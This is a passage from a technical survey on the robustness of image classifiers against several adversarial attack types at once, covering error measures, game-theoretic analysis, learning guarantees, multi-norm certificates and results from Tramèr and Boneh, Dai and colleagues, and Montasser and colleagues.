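$$2\,(\text{union error}-\text{average error}).$$

In the example, the share of inputs that fall to exactly one attack is $2(0.6-0.35)=0.5$, which matches inputs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise. Its average error was 35.9% and its union error was 38.9%, so only about 6% of the test images fell to one attack and withstood the other. They conclude from such small gaps between the two errors that, on most images, their networks were robust either to all the attack types or to none.

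The overlap can be much smaller when there are more types of attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies for many CIFAR-10 networks, and the table shows three of these results as error rates. The first two networks faced $\ell_2$ noise, $\ell_\infty$ noise, small spatial shifts and colour changes. The third faced these and eight other types, such as simulated snow.

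| Network | Attack types in the test | Average error | Worst-type error | Union error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last trained on the strongest of four attacks for each image | 4 | 42.3% | 62.2% | 64.0% |
| Last trained on one of four attacks per batch, with a penalty on changes in the output | 4 | 41.2% | 63.6% | 65.1% |
| Trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise only, with a penalty on changes in the output under random noise | 12 | 48.4% | 73.4% | 91.6% |

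In the first two rows, the $\ell_\infty$ attack accounts for nearly all the failures, so the union error is only slightly above the worst-type error. In the third row, no single type fools the network on more than 73.4% of images, but for 91.6% of images, at least one of the twelve does. The first two rows also show that the choice of measure can decide which defence looks better, because the second network has the lower average error but the first has the lower worst-type and union errors.

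### Choosing the frequencies

Worst-type error is also the highest average error that an attacker can cause by choosing the weights:

$$\max_T \mathrm{err}(M;T)=\max_{w}\sum_T w_T\,\mathrm{err}(M;T).$$

The weighted sum is linear in the weights, so it is largest when all the weight is on one attack. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) uses this to write training over several tasks or attacks as a min-max problem. It also penalizes the distance between the worst-case loss and the average loss, which gives a compromise between the two.

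The earlier table of two classifiers and two attacks is a game of this kind. Classifier 1 has errors of 0.2 and 0.6, so its average error is 0.4 and its worst-type error is 0.6. Its union error is between 0.6 and 0.8, but we can't calculate the exact value from the table.

The coin toss between the classifiers guarantees an expected error of 0.4 only if the attacker uses the same attack, or the same random mix of attacks, on every input. An attacker who chooses between A and B separately for each input might raise the expected error above 0.4, even without seeing the result of the toss, because some inputs may be vulnerable mainly to A and others mainly to B.

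### One merged attack space

Union error has a property that the average and worst-type errors lack. Put all the altered inputs that any attack in $K$ permits into one set:

$$T_\cup(x)=\bigcup_{T\in K}T(x).$$

Choosing the worst type and then the worst altered input of that type gives the same loss as choosing the worst altered input from the merged set:

$$\max_{T\in K}\;\max_{x'\in T(x)}\ell(M(x'),y)\;=\;\max_{x'\in T_\cup(x)}\ell(M(x'),y).$$

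Averaging both sides over the data shows that the union error for $K$ is the ordinary robust error for the single attack space $T_\cup$. Tramèr and Boneh define union error this way. For union error, an attacker with several attacks is therefore equivalent to an attacker with one larger attack, and a theorem that holds for every attack space also holds for $T_\cup$.

However, the merged space may not be convex, even if each attack space is. For example, if an input is at the origin of the plane and the attacker can use either $\ell_\infty$ noise up to 1 or $\ell_1$ noise up to 1.5, the attacker can reach $(1,1)$ with the first and $(1.5,0)$ with the second. The point halfway between them, $(1.25,0.5)$, has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1.25 and an $\ell_1$ size of 1.75, so neither attack can reach it. A theorem or search method that needs a convex space may therefore fail on the merged one.

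Testers usually run a separate procedure for each attack type instead of searching the merged space directly, and count an input as misclassified if any procedure succeeds. As in the single-attack game, the measured error can be too low but not too high.

In the example, the average error is 0.35, and no attack space has a robust error equal to it. There are ten equally likely inputs, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. For each input, an attack space either contains a mistake or doesn't, so its robust error must be a multiple of 0.1.

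No single attack space gives the worst-type error for every model either, but for a different reason. Take two equally likely inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with different labels. Attack A can move them to $a_1$ and $a_2$, and attack B can move them to $b_1$ and $b_2$, with all four points different. Suppose the robust error under some attack space $S$ equaled the worst-type error for every model. A model that errs only at $a_1$ has a worst-type error of ½, so $S(x_1)$ must contain $a_1$. A model that errs only at $b_2$ also has a worst-type error of ½, so $S(x_2)$ must contain $b_2$. A model that errs at both points then has a robust error of 1 under $S$, but its worst-type error is still ½, because A fools it only on $x_1$ and B only on $x_2$.

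Average error also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds a version of B with a smaller limit to the ten-input example, and it fools the model only on input 6. The attacker gains no new options, and the worst-type and union errors stay at 0.4 and 0.6. But the average with equal weights drops from 0.35 to about 0.27, although the model is no safer.

### Attacks in combination

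A merged attack space lets the attacker either add noise to an image or shift it, but not add noise to a shifted image. Dai and colleagues cover this case with composed error. If $K$ contains $k$ attack spaces with ideal attacks $P_1,\dots,P_k$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{i_1,\dots,i_k}\ell\big(M(P_{i_1}(\cdots P_{i_k}(x,y,M)\cdots)),y\big)\Big].$$

Each attack starts from the output of the one before, and the attacker picks the worst sequence for each input. The formula allows the same attack to appear more than once. With two types in $K$, the attacker could apply $\ell_2$ noise of strength 0.5 twice and end up at a distance of 1 from the original, which no single attack in $K$ permits.

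Composed attacks are at least as strong as the union if every attack may leave its current input unchanged, as attacks within norm balls can. The attacker can then start with the attack type that gives the highest loss on the original input. Later attacks won't lower the loss, because each one maximizes it over a set that includes its current input.

If attacks can't leave an input unchanged, composing them can make the attacker weaker. Suppose attack A moves a number exactly 1 to the left and attack B moves it exactly 1 to the right. If a model errs only at −1 and 1, either attack alone fools it on the input 0. But every sequence of two attacks ends at −2, 0 or 2, where the model is right. The union error on this input is therefore 1, and the composed error is 0.

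The formula also assumes an attacker who looks only one step ahead. Suppose an input is at 0 and the model errs at 1.5 and above. Attack A can move the input by up to 1, and attack B by up to 0.8. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, every point the first attack can reach has a loss of 0. The first attack may therefore leave the input at 0, and the second then cannot reach 1.5. An attacker who plans both steps can move the input to 1 and then to 1.8. The points that such an attacker can reach again form a single attack space, so the error under planned combinations is also an ordinary robust error.

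Composition gives the attacker more total strength as well as more variety. Tramèr and Boneh limit the added strength with a shared budget. Their attacker chooses $\beta$ from 0 to 1, then uses the first attack at $\beta$ times its full strength and the second at $1-\beta$ times. The attacker can still use one attack alone by setting $\beta$ to 1 or 0, so the resulting error is never below the union error.

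For a linear classifier with two labels and two kinds of $\ell_p$ noise, an attacker who splits the budget between the two attacks does no better than one who uses only the stronger attack. Suppose that at full strength the first attack can lower the correct label's score by at most $a$, and the second by at most $b$. A mixture that gives a fraction $\beta$ of the budget to the first attack and the rest to the second can lower the score by at most $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$.

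Tramèr and Boneh prove, however, that for a simple data distribution and under some conditions on the weights, mixing noise with small rotations and shifts causes a strictly higher error than the union of the two attacks, even for a linear classifier. A likely reason is that rotations and shifts have diminishing returns, so half the budget does more than half the damage and leaves the other half for noise.

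They tested networks that they had trained on the worst attack type for each input:

| Data and attacks | Union error | Error with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts | 16.2% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts | 34.3% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ noise with $\ell_1$ noise | 38.9% | 42.0% |

On MNIST the error more than doubled, so a low union error can be badly misleading if the attacker can combine attacks. Tramèr and Boneh read the last row as agreeing with the linear result, since networks behave almost linearly near the data. The error still rose by three percentage points, so the agreement is only approximate.

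### Close to the best, or good enough

The 2023 game allows several attacks instead of one, and it also changes the win condition. It replaces the absolute limit $\delta_r$ on robust error with a ratio limit $\gamma$, and it drops the limit $\delta_c$ on clean error.

Suppose the lowest achievable error is 0.5 and the defender's model has an error of 0.6. The ratio is 1.2, so the defender wins if $\gamma = 1.25$. Under an absolute limit of 0.4, every defender would lose. The opposite can happen when the problem is easy. If the lowest achievable error is 0.01, a model with an error of 0.02 has a ratio of 2 and loses at $\gamma = 1.25$, although it meets a limit of 0.4. If some model achieves an error of 0, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is 0.

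Dai and colleagues compare each model with the best achievable result because attacks differ in difficulty, and one very strong attack can dominate a measure such as union accuracy. If even the best model can only guess under that attack, every defence will have low union accuracy, however well it was designed. The ratio adjusts for this. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how often it will fail, and a model close to the best achievable result may still be useless if that result is poor.

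The relative limit also moves when the set of attacks changes. Suppose the lowest achievable error under A alone is 0.3 and the defender's model has error 0.4. The ratio is about 1.33, so the defender loses at $\gamma=1.25$. Now add B, and suppose the lowest achievable union error is 0.5 and the model's is 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.2 and the defender wins, even though the attacker has more options and the model is the same. With an absolute limit on union error, adding an attack can never turn a loss into a win.

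Nobody can compute the lowest achievable error for large networks, so the *MultiRobustBench* benchmark estimates it. For each attack, Dai and colleagues trained three small networks against that attack alone and averaged their accuracy. A defence's score is its accuracy divided by this average, multiplied by 100. Because the average comes from small networks, a larger or better-trained network can score above 100.

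A ratio of accuracies can also rank models differently from the game's ratio of errors. A model with error 0.6, where the best is 0.5, has an error ratio of 1.2 and an accuracy ratio of 80%. A model with error 0.02, where the best is 0.01, has a worse error ratio of 2 but a better accuracy ratio of about 99%.

The 2023 game doesn't limit clean error, which matters even with one attack. On the line with $r=0.6$, the classifier that always answers 0 has a robust error of 0.5, the lowest possible. Its ratio is therefore 1, and it wins the 2023 game at any $\gamma$ of 1 or more. But it gets half of the unaltered inputs wrong, so it loses the single-attack game with $\delta_c=0.1$.

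One fix is to add an attack to $K$ that leaves every input unchanged, as Dai and colleagues do in their benchmark. Clean error then becomes one of the per-attack errors and can have its own limit. Adding this attack doesn't change worst-type or union error, because any attack that is allowed to leave the input unchanged already causes at least as much error.

Dai and colleagues say that their game reduces to the single-attack game when $K$ contains one attack. The moves do match if the defender knows that attack, except that the attacker no longer chooses a search procedure. All the error measures also become the same number. But the win condition is still a ratio with no separate limit on clean error, so a defender can win one game and lose the other with the same model. The game for growing knowledge sets in their 2024 position paper comes closer to reducing to the single-attack game, because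 it uses absolute limits, including one on clean error.

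## Which guarantees for one attack also hold for a set of attacks?

If the attacker can choose a different attack for each input, a set of attacks is equivalent to a single attack space, the union of the individual ones. A theorem that holds for every attack space therefore also holds for a set of attacks. A theorem whose proof uses the shape of a ball may not, because the union of two balls is usually neither a ball nor convex. The case where the attacker must use one attack type on the whole test set must be analyzed separately, because no single attack space reproduces the error under the worst attack type for every model.

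### Learning from finitely many altered versions

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and Inference in the Presence of Corrupted Inputs*, studied an attacker who can replace each input with one of finitely many corrupted versions. They treated learning as a zero-sum game, which the two sides can solve by playing it repeatedly. The attacker keeps weights on the corrupted versions of each training example. In each round, the learner finds the classifier with the lowest error on the weighted versions, and the attacker then shifts some weight towards the versions this classifier gets wrong.

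Alternating best replies went round in a cycle in the example of Balcan and colleagues because the attacker changed everything at once. Here the weights change gradually, and the average play approaches an equilibrium. If each input has $k$ versions, the standard analysis shows that after $T$ rounds a random choice among all the classifiers found so far has a robust error on the training data within

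$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2T}}$$

of the lowest that any mixture can achieve.

The guarantee doesn't depend on which attack produced each version of an input, so the defender can put the versions from several attacks into one list. With 50 versions per input, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 196 rounds. Adding a second attack with another 50 versions per input raises this to 231.

The defender also needs the robust error on new inputs to be close to the error on the training examples. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A training set of $m$ examples with $k$ versions each contains $km$ points, and a standard result (Sauer's lemma) says that the class can label these in at most $(ekm/d)^d$ ways. The labelling determines which examples the classifier gets right on every version. So if the class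 can produce all $2^m$ patterns of robust successes and failures, then

$$2^m \le \left(\frac{ekm}{d}\right)^d.$$

This limits $m$ to about $3d$ when $k=1$ and about $15d$ when $k=1000$. The number of training examples needed grows roughly in proportion to this limit, and so only logarithmically with the number of versions.

The argument fails for a norm ball, which contains infinitely many altered inputs. *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that a finite VC dimension is still enough for any attack space, including merged ones. "Improperly" means that the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote among several of its members.

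### Learning from attack oracles

The 2019 method needs an explicit description of the attack space. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces the description with a perfect attack oracle. The learner gives the oracle a classifier and a labelled example. The oracle either returns a permitted alteration of the example that the classifier mislabels, or confirms that none exists.

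Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its classifier after a mistake. CycleRobust goes through the training examples and queries the oracle on each. Whenever the oracle returns an altered input, the online learner trains on it with the correct label. The algorithm stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns no altered inputs.

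How long CycleRobust takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best online learner when some classifier in the class gets every label right. For threshold classifiers with 1,024 possible positions, the Littlestone dimension is 10, because the learner can find the right position by repeated halving. Every pass except the last includes at least one mistake, so CycleRobust needs at most 11 passes. With 1,000 training examples, that is at most 11,000 calls to the oracle.

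To defend against $k$ attacks at once, Montasser and colleagues suggest building a separate oracle for each attack and calling them in turn. If the separate oracles are perfect, so is the combined one. Any misclassified input that one of them returns also lies in the merged space, so the combined oracle can return it. If all $k$ find no misclassified input, the merged space contains none. In the example, three attacks would require at most 33,000 calls.

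This doesn't work when attacks are combined. If the noise oracle finds no mistake, it returns no altered input for the shift oracle to shift, even when noise followed by a shift would fool the classifier. The defender needs a new oracle that searches the combinations directly.

The table shows how the main bounds grow when some classifier in the class has zero robust error. It leaves out constants, logarithms, and the dependence on the required accuracy. Here $\mathrm{lit}$ is the Littlestone dimension, and $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped.

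| What the learner has | Training examples | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|
| A full description of the attack space | $d\,d^*$ | None |
| An oracle, with CycleRobust | $\mathrm{lit}$ | $\mathrm{lit}^2$ |
| An oracle, with a more elaborate method | $d\,d^{*2}$ | $\mathrm{lit}$ times a factor exponential in $d^2d^{*2}$ |

None of these bounds contains the number of attacks. Adding attacks increases the computation needed for each call to the combined oracle, but not the number of training examples the learner needs.

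However, the assumption of zero robust error can hold for each attack and fail for the merged space. Take two equally likely inputs with different labels, at $(0,0)$ and $(2.5,1)$. One attack adds $\ell_\infty$ noise up to 1, and the other adds $\ell_1$ noise up to 1.5. The two $\ell_\infty$ boxes don't overlap, and neither do the two $\ell_1$ balls, so a classifier can have zero robust error against either attack alone. But an attacker who has both can move the first input to $(1,1)$ with $\ell_\infty$ noise and the second to the same point with $\ell_1$ noise, so the lowest possible robust error is ½.

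Montasser and colleagues also consider the case where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. A simple method guarantees a robust error of at most twice the lowest in the class, plus a small margin. In the two-point example, this only guarantees an error of at most 1, which is true of every classifier. A second method removes the factor of two, but its number of oracle calls can grow exponentially with the number of training examples.

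### What the learner loses without a description

A defender who has only an oracle can learn fewer classes than one who knows the attack space. Suppose the input 0 has label 0 and the attacker can move it anywhere up to a point $a$, while the input 1 has label 1 and the attacker can move it anywhere down to just above $a$. Only a threshold at exactly $a$ is robust on both inputs. The attack space reveals $a$ directly, but a defender with only an oracle has to search for it, and if $a$ can be any real number, the oracle's answers can be chosen so that the search never ends. Thresholds on the real line have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

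Montasser and colleagues prove that this limit is general. A learner with a perfect attack oracle can robustly learn a class for every attack space if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. For 1,024 thresholds, their lower bound is about five oracle calls, even for a learner that knows the distribution of unaltered inputs.

They then replace the oracle with a live attacker, who sees the current classifier and attacks a stream of new inputs. The defender classifies each altered input, then learns its true label and may update the classifier. If some classifier in the class is robust to every allowed attack, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension. That classifier labels every altered input correctly, so the online learner's mistake bound applies to the stream of altered inputs.

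With 1,024 thresholds, the attacker therefore succeeds at most ten times in total. This limit holds for any number of attack types, however often the attacker switches between them, and the defender doesn't need a list of the attacks. In practice the hard part is probably getting the true label after every attack, since a defender may not find out that a mistake happened.

Real attack procedures such as PGD are imperfect oracles because they can miss a classifier's mistakes. For this case, Montasser and colleagues keep training until one classifier has withstood enough attacks in a row. If some classifier in the class has zero error against the procedure, the trained classifier will probably have low error against the same procedure on new inputs. A stronger procedure may still fool it often.

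This weaker guarantee also extends to a finite list of procedures. The defender can run them one after another, return the first altered input that causes a mistake, and treat the sequence as a single procedure. If any procedure in the list succeeds, so does the sequence. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee can cover a family of procedures, such as all those that use only gradients.

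All these results apply only to classification with two labels, and they are not yet practical for training. A perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple attack spaces. The more elaborate method also queries the oracle on classifiers outside the class, which a practical attack program might not accept.

### Equilibria over a merged space

Most of the equilibrium results for a single attack survive a merger of finitely many attacks, although some of them were stated for balls.

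| Result for one attack | What the proof needs from the attack space | Finite merged space |
|---|---|---|
| Zero duality gap (Meunier and colleagues) | Closed and bounded, including when the input varies | Carries over |
| Stackelberg equilibrium (Gao and colleagues) | Closed and bounded | Carries over |
| With two labels, some deterministic classifier matches any mixture (Gnecco Heredia and colleagues) | Nothing about its shape | Carries over |
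| Pure equilibrium with two labels (Pydi and Jog) | Inputs at most $2r$ apart share a reachable midpoint | Needs a new proof |

The theorem of Meunier and colleagues requires the set of altered distributions to be convex and compact. The set is convex whatever the shape of the attack space. Compactness requires that the attacker can reach any altered input it can get arbitrarily close to. Closed norm balls with fixed radii meet this condition, and so does a union of finitely many of them.

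A set of infinitely many attacks can break the condition. Suppose the attacker has one attack that allows changes of size up to 0.1, another up to 0.19, another up to 0.199, and so on. Together, these attacks allow every change smaller than 0.2, but not a change of exactly 0.2. If the model errs only at a distance of 0.2, the attacker can get as close as it likes to a mistake without causing one. Adding changes of exactly 0.2 restores the condition.

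The threshold argument of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues doesn't use balls, so it also holds in a merged space. With two labels and no restriction on the classifier, randomising still doesn't help against an attacker who chooses an attack type for each input.

The midpoint argument fails in the two-point example. The midpoint between the inputs is $(1.25,0.5)$, which neither attack can reach from either input, but the attacker still confuses the defender at $(1,1)$. A proof for merged spaces therefore has to depend on whether two attack spaces overlap, not on how far apart the inputs are.

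Such a proof exists for finitely many inputs and two labels. Two inputs conflict if they have different labels and their attack spaces overlap. The attacker pairs as much probability as possible between conflicting inputs and moves each pair to a shared point, where every classifier gets one of the two wrong. The defender accepts errors on a set containing at least one input from every conflicting pair, and labels the attack spaces of the remaining inputs correctly. A classical theorem on matchings and covers implies that the largest error the attacker can force this way equals the smallest error the defender has to accept, so neither side can improve. Feige and colleagues described optimal play in a closely related problem in the same terms.

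### An attacker who commits to one type

The worst-type error leads to a different game, in which the attacker picks one of $N$ attack types for the whole test set and the defender picks a model. Each entry in the payoff table is the error of one model under one attack type, as in the earlier table with two classifiers and two attacks. The attacker commits to a type before the defender draws a model at random, but each entry assumes the ideal attack of that type against the drawn model.

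This game needs none of the conditions on distances or closed sets. If the defender has finitely many models, von Neumann's theorem applies directly. With infinitely many models, it still doesn't matter who announces a mixed strategy first, because the attacker has only $N$ moves and every error lies between 0 and 1.

A mixed strategy could in principle involve a huge number of models. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, show that a short list with equal weights is almost as good. Against $N$ attacks, a random choice among

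$$k \ge \frac{\ln N}{2g^2}$$

models can come within $g$ of the value of the game, where the same model may appear on the list more than once. For $N=9$ and $g=0.1$, that is 110 models. For a million attacks it is 691. The number of models that the defender could have chosen from doesn't matter.

In the proof, the defender draws $k$ models at random from the best mixed strategy. For any one attack, the expected error of a drawn model is at most the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average error of the $k$ models exceeds the value by $g$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2kg^2}$. The expected number of attacks for which this happens is therefore at most $Ne^{-2kg^2}$. If $k$ is greater than $\ln N/(2g^2)$, this number is below 1, so for at least one possible draw, the average error is less than $g$ above the value for every attack.

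The gap $g$ is a fraction of the range of payoffs. If every error in the table lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the range is 0.4, so 110 models come within 0.04 of the value.

With nine attacks, the result is less useful than it looks. When the defender has a finite list of models, some exact optimal strategy uses at most as many models as there are attacks, so nine models with suitable weights would do better than 110 with equal weights. The result becomes useful when $N$ is very large or the defender doesn't know the best weights. The repeated play described earlier can also find a list of the length given by the result. In each round, the attacker adjusts the weights on the $N$ attacks, and the defender adds the model that does best against them.

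*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) applies the result to a game in which each side can choose any circuit up to a given size. The attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly altered version of a given one, and the defender may flag suspicious inputs. The logarithm of the number of circuits of size $s$ is proportional to $s$, up to a logarithmic factor. A near-optimal mix therefore needs about $s$ circuits of size $s$, with a total size of about $s^2$.

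This explains the quadratic gap in their main result for classification. For every task that a small enough circuit can learn, there is either an attack that fools every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's resources, or a defence that withstands every attacker with less than about the square root of the defender's resources, or both. Their proof relies on each input having only one correct label. For tasks with many valid answers, they construct an example where neither exists when the gap is somewhat less than quadratic.

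The value of the table does not protect a defender against an attacker who chooses a type for each input. Suppose two classifiers fail on the following inputs out of ten:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1–2 | 5–10 |
| Classifier 2 | 1–6 | 9–10 |

These are the errors of 0.2 and 0.6 from the earlier table. Choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin toss gives an expected error of 0.4 under either attack. But an attacker who uses A on inputs 1 to 6 and B on the rest always succeeds on four inputs and succeeds with probability ½ on the other six, which raises the expected error to 0.7.

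The bound on the number of models still holds for this attacker. For each input, the expected size of the largest of $N$ sampling errors is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2k)}$, and averaging over inputs doesn't change this. So 110 models can come within 0.1 of the best mixture against nine attacks, where "best" now means best in the harder game.

### Solving the table by linear programming

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, build such a table from real defences and attacks. They estimate the accuracy $R_{d,a}$ of each defence $d$ under each attack $a$ on a sample of images. The defender then chooses probabilities $\lambda_d$ to solve

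$$\max_{\lambda,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d \lambda_d R_{d,a} \ge v \;\text{ for every attack } a,\qquad \sum_d\lambda_d=1,\quad \lambda_d\ge0.$$

The solution gives the highest accuracy $v$ that the defender can guarantee against every attack in the table. The problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For the earlier two-by-two table, the accuracies are 0.8 and 0.4, and the solution is equal probabilities and $v=0.6$, which matches the earlier expected error of 0.4.

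The CIFAR-10 experiment used seven single defences. Two apply random transformations to the image, two use a form of adversarial training, and two are spiking neural networks. The seventh runs an attack on one network and classifies the result with a second network. The defender could also combine several of these defences by vote. The table included an attack that leaves the image unchanged, so that the program would account for clean accuracy.

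Mixing defences helped because attacks designed for one often failed against another. On average, only 21.6% of images altered to fool one defence also fooled the other defences. Rathbun and colleagues therefore built an attack that combines gradients from several defences and averages over their random transformations.

They also tested a version with detection, in which the defender rejects an image if no label wins the vote outright. A rejected attack counts as a success for the defender. The table shows how often each defence withstood the most successful single attack:

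| Data | Best single defence | Mixture | Mixture with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 63% | 82.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 11% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

About half of the improvement on CIFAR-10, and most of it on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of a large photograph collection), came from letting the defender reject images. Detection lowered the mixture's clean accuracy considerably, from 96.2% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.6% to 67.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

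All the attacks in the table search the same $\ell_\infty$ ball with a limit of 0.031, so the figures compare different procedures for one attack type and don't show robustness to several types. An attacker could try every procedure on each image and keep whichever works best, as in the ten-input example, so the success rate of the best single procedure probably understates the danger.

The guarantee also covers only the attacks in the table, and adding another attack as a column can lower the value but never raise it. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted their combined attack to the detector's voting rule, its success rate against a detector made of undefended models rose by 50% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The linear program could also include noise, shifts and colour changes as columns, because its only input is one number for each pair of defence and attack.

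### Certificates for several norms

A certificate guarantees that no permitted change to a particular input will fool the model. If a model has a certificate for an input under each of several attacks, it also has one for that input under the merged space. The defender has to check each input separately because, as with union error, the number of inputs certified under each attack doesn't determine the number certified under the merged space. Certificates for two different models can't be combined in this way.

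A certificate for one norm can also give certificates for others, because a bound on one norm implies bounds on the others. The $\ell_2$ size of a change is never larger than its $\ell_1$ size, so an $\ell_2$ certificate with radius 0.5 from randomised smoothing also covers $\ell_1$ changes up to 0.5. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, the radius is divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the radius falls to about 0.009, or 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

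Croce and Hein (2020), in *Provable Robustness Against All Adversarial $\ell_p$-Perturbations for $p\ge1$*, get much more from a pair of certificates for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. The idea is easiest to see for a linear classifier with weights $w$ and two labels. Suppose the correct label leads by a score of $s$. Noise with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon_\infty$ can lower the lead by at most $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$, and noise with an $\ell_1$ limit of $\varepsilon_1$ can lower it by at most $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$. If the classifier withstands both, neither number exceeds $s$. An $\ell_2$ change of size $r$ can lower the lead by at most $r\|w\|_2$, and

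$$\|w\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

The classifier therefore also withstands every $\ell_2$ change up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$. The same argument for a general $p$ gives a radius of at least

$$\varepsilon_1^{1/p}\,\varepsilon_\infty^{1-1/p}.$$

On MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, with certified radii of $\varepsilon_1=1$ in $\ell_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=0.1$ in $\ell_\infty$, the $\ell_\infty$ certificate alone gives an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1. The largest $\ell_2$ ball that fits inside the union of the two certified balls has a radius of about 0.105. The combined argument, which uses the convex hull of the two balls, gives a radius of about 0.316, three times as large.

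The gain comes from points outside both balls. The region where a linear classifier gives the correct label is convex, so if it contains both balls, it also contains every point on a line segment between them. A nonlinear classifier may misclassify some of these points. With the earlier limits of 1 for $\ell_\infty$ noise and 1.5 for $\ell_1$ noise, a classifier could misclassify only the point $(1.05,0.5)$ and still have valid certificates for both attacks on an input at the origin. That point is at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.16, which is within the radius of $\sqrt{1.5\times1}\approx1.22$ that the two limits guarantee for a linear classifier.

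Croce and Hein extend the argument to ReLU networks, which are linear within separate regions of the input space. Each region is a convex polytope, and so is the part of it where the network gives the correct label. If that part contains both balls around an input, it also contains everything between them, so the larger $\ell_p$ radius is valid. Their training method therefore pushes the edges of the region and the decision boundary away from each training example in both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance. A certificate that covers only the two balls, and not the space between them, doesn't give the larger radius.

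The argument also doesn't extend to shifts, rotations or colour changes, because these don't form norm balls and so the inequality between norms has no direct counterpart for them. A defender who wants certificates against both noise and rotations still has to prove each one for the same model.

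## What does it cost to defend against several known attacks at once?

One model that withstands both noise and rotations can be much harder to find than two models that each withstand one of them. To measure the difference, a researcher can train a specialist against each attack and compare the specialists with one model trained against all the attacks. If the specialists are the best possible, the single model's union accuracy (1 minus its union error) cannot exceed the accuracy of the weakest specialist under the attack it was trained against. Any shortfall from that level is accuracy lost because the attacks conflict.

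### Two attacks that rule each other out

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data the conflict is total. Their inputs have one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak features, and the labels 1 and −1 are equally common. Given the label $y$, the features are independent, with

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

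Each weak feature follows a bell curve whose mean is only slightly above or below zero, so it predicts the label poorly by itself, though the sum of thousands of them predicts it well.

The attacker can use $\ell_\infty$ noise up to $2\eta$ or $\ell_1$ noise up to 2. The $\ell_\infty$ noise is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, but it can shift every weak feature by $2\eta$, making them typical of the other label. The $\ell_1$ noise can reverse the strong feature, but it barely changes the sum of the weak ones.

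Take $d=10{,}000$, $\alpha=3$ and $p_0=0.95$, so that $\eta=0.03$. The errors of three simple classifiers are then:

| Classifier | $\ell_\infty$ noise up to 0.06 | $\ell_1$ noise up to 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

By the theorem, no classifier has an average error below ½, so none does better than one that ignores the input. The proof needs only one fixed change for each attack. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts every weak feature by $-2y\eta$, and the $\ell_1$ attacker replaces $x_0$ with $-x_0$.

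Consider an input with label 1 after the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Its strong feature is typical of label 1 and its weak features are typical of label −1. An input with label −1 looks exactly the same after the $\ell_1$ attack, because that attack reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers 1 on such inputs. Let $b$ be the probability that it answers 1 on the opposite mix, where the strong feature is typical of −1 and the weak ones of 1. Then

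$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty=\tfrac12(a+1-b),\qquad \text{accuracy under } \ell_1=\tfrac12(b+1-a).$$

The two accuracies add up to 1 for any classifier. An ideal attack causes at least as much error as these fixed changes, so the average, worst-type and union errors are all at least ½.

Randomising doesn't help the defender, since $a$ and $b$ can also be probabilities over the defender's coin tosses. Moving second doesn't help either, because neither change depends on the classifier. Knowing the attack type would help, because the defender could then use the strong feature against $\ell_\infty$ noise, with 5% error, and the weak ones against $\ell_1$ noise, with 0.1% error.

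Tramèr and Boneh call two attack types mutually exclusive if every model's average error over them is at least 1 divided by the number of labels. With two equally common labels, this threshold is 50%, which is the error of a model that always gives the same answer. The definition makes less sense with ten equally common labels, because the threshold falls to 10% while the error of such a model rises to 90%.

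### Noise against small shifts

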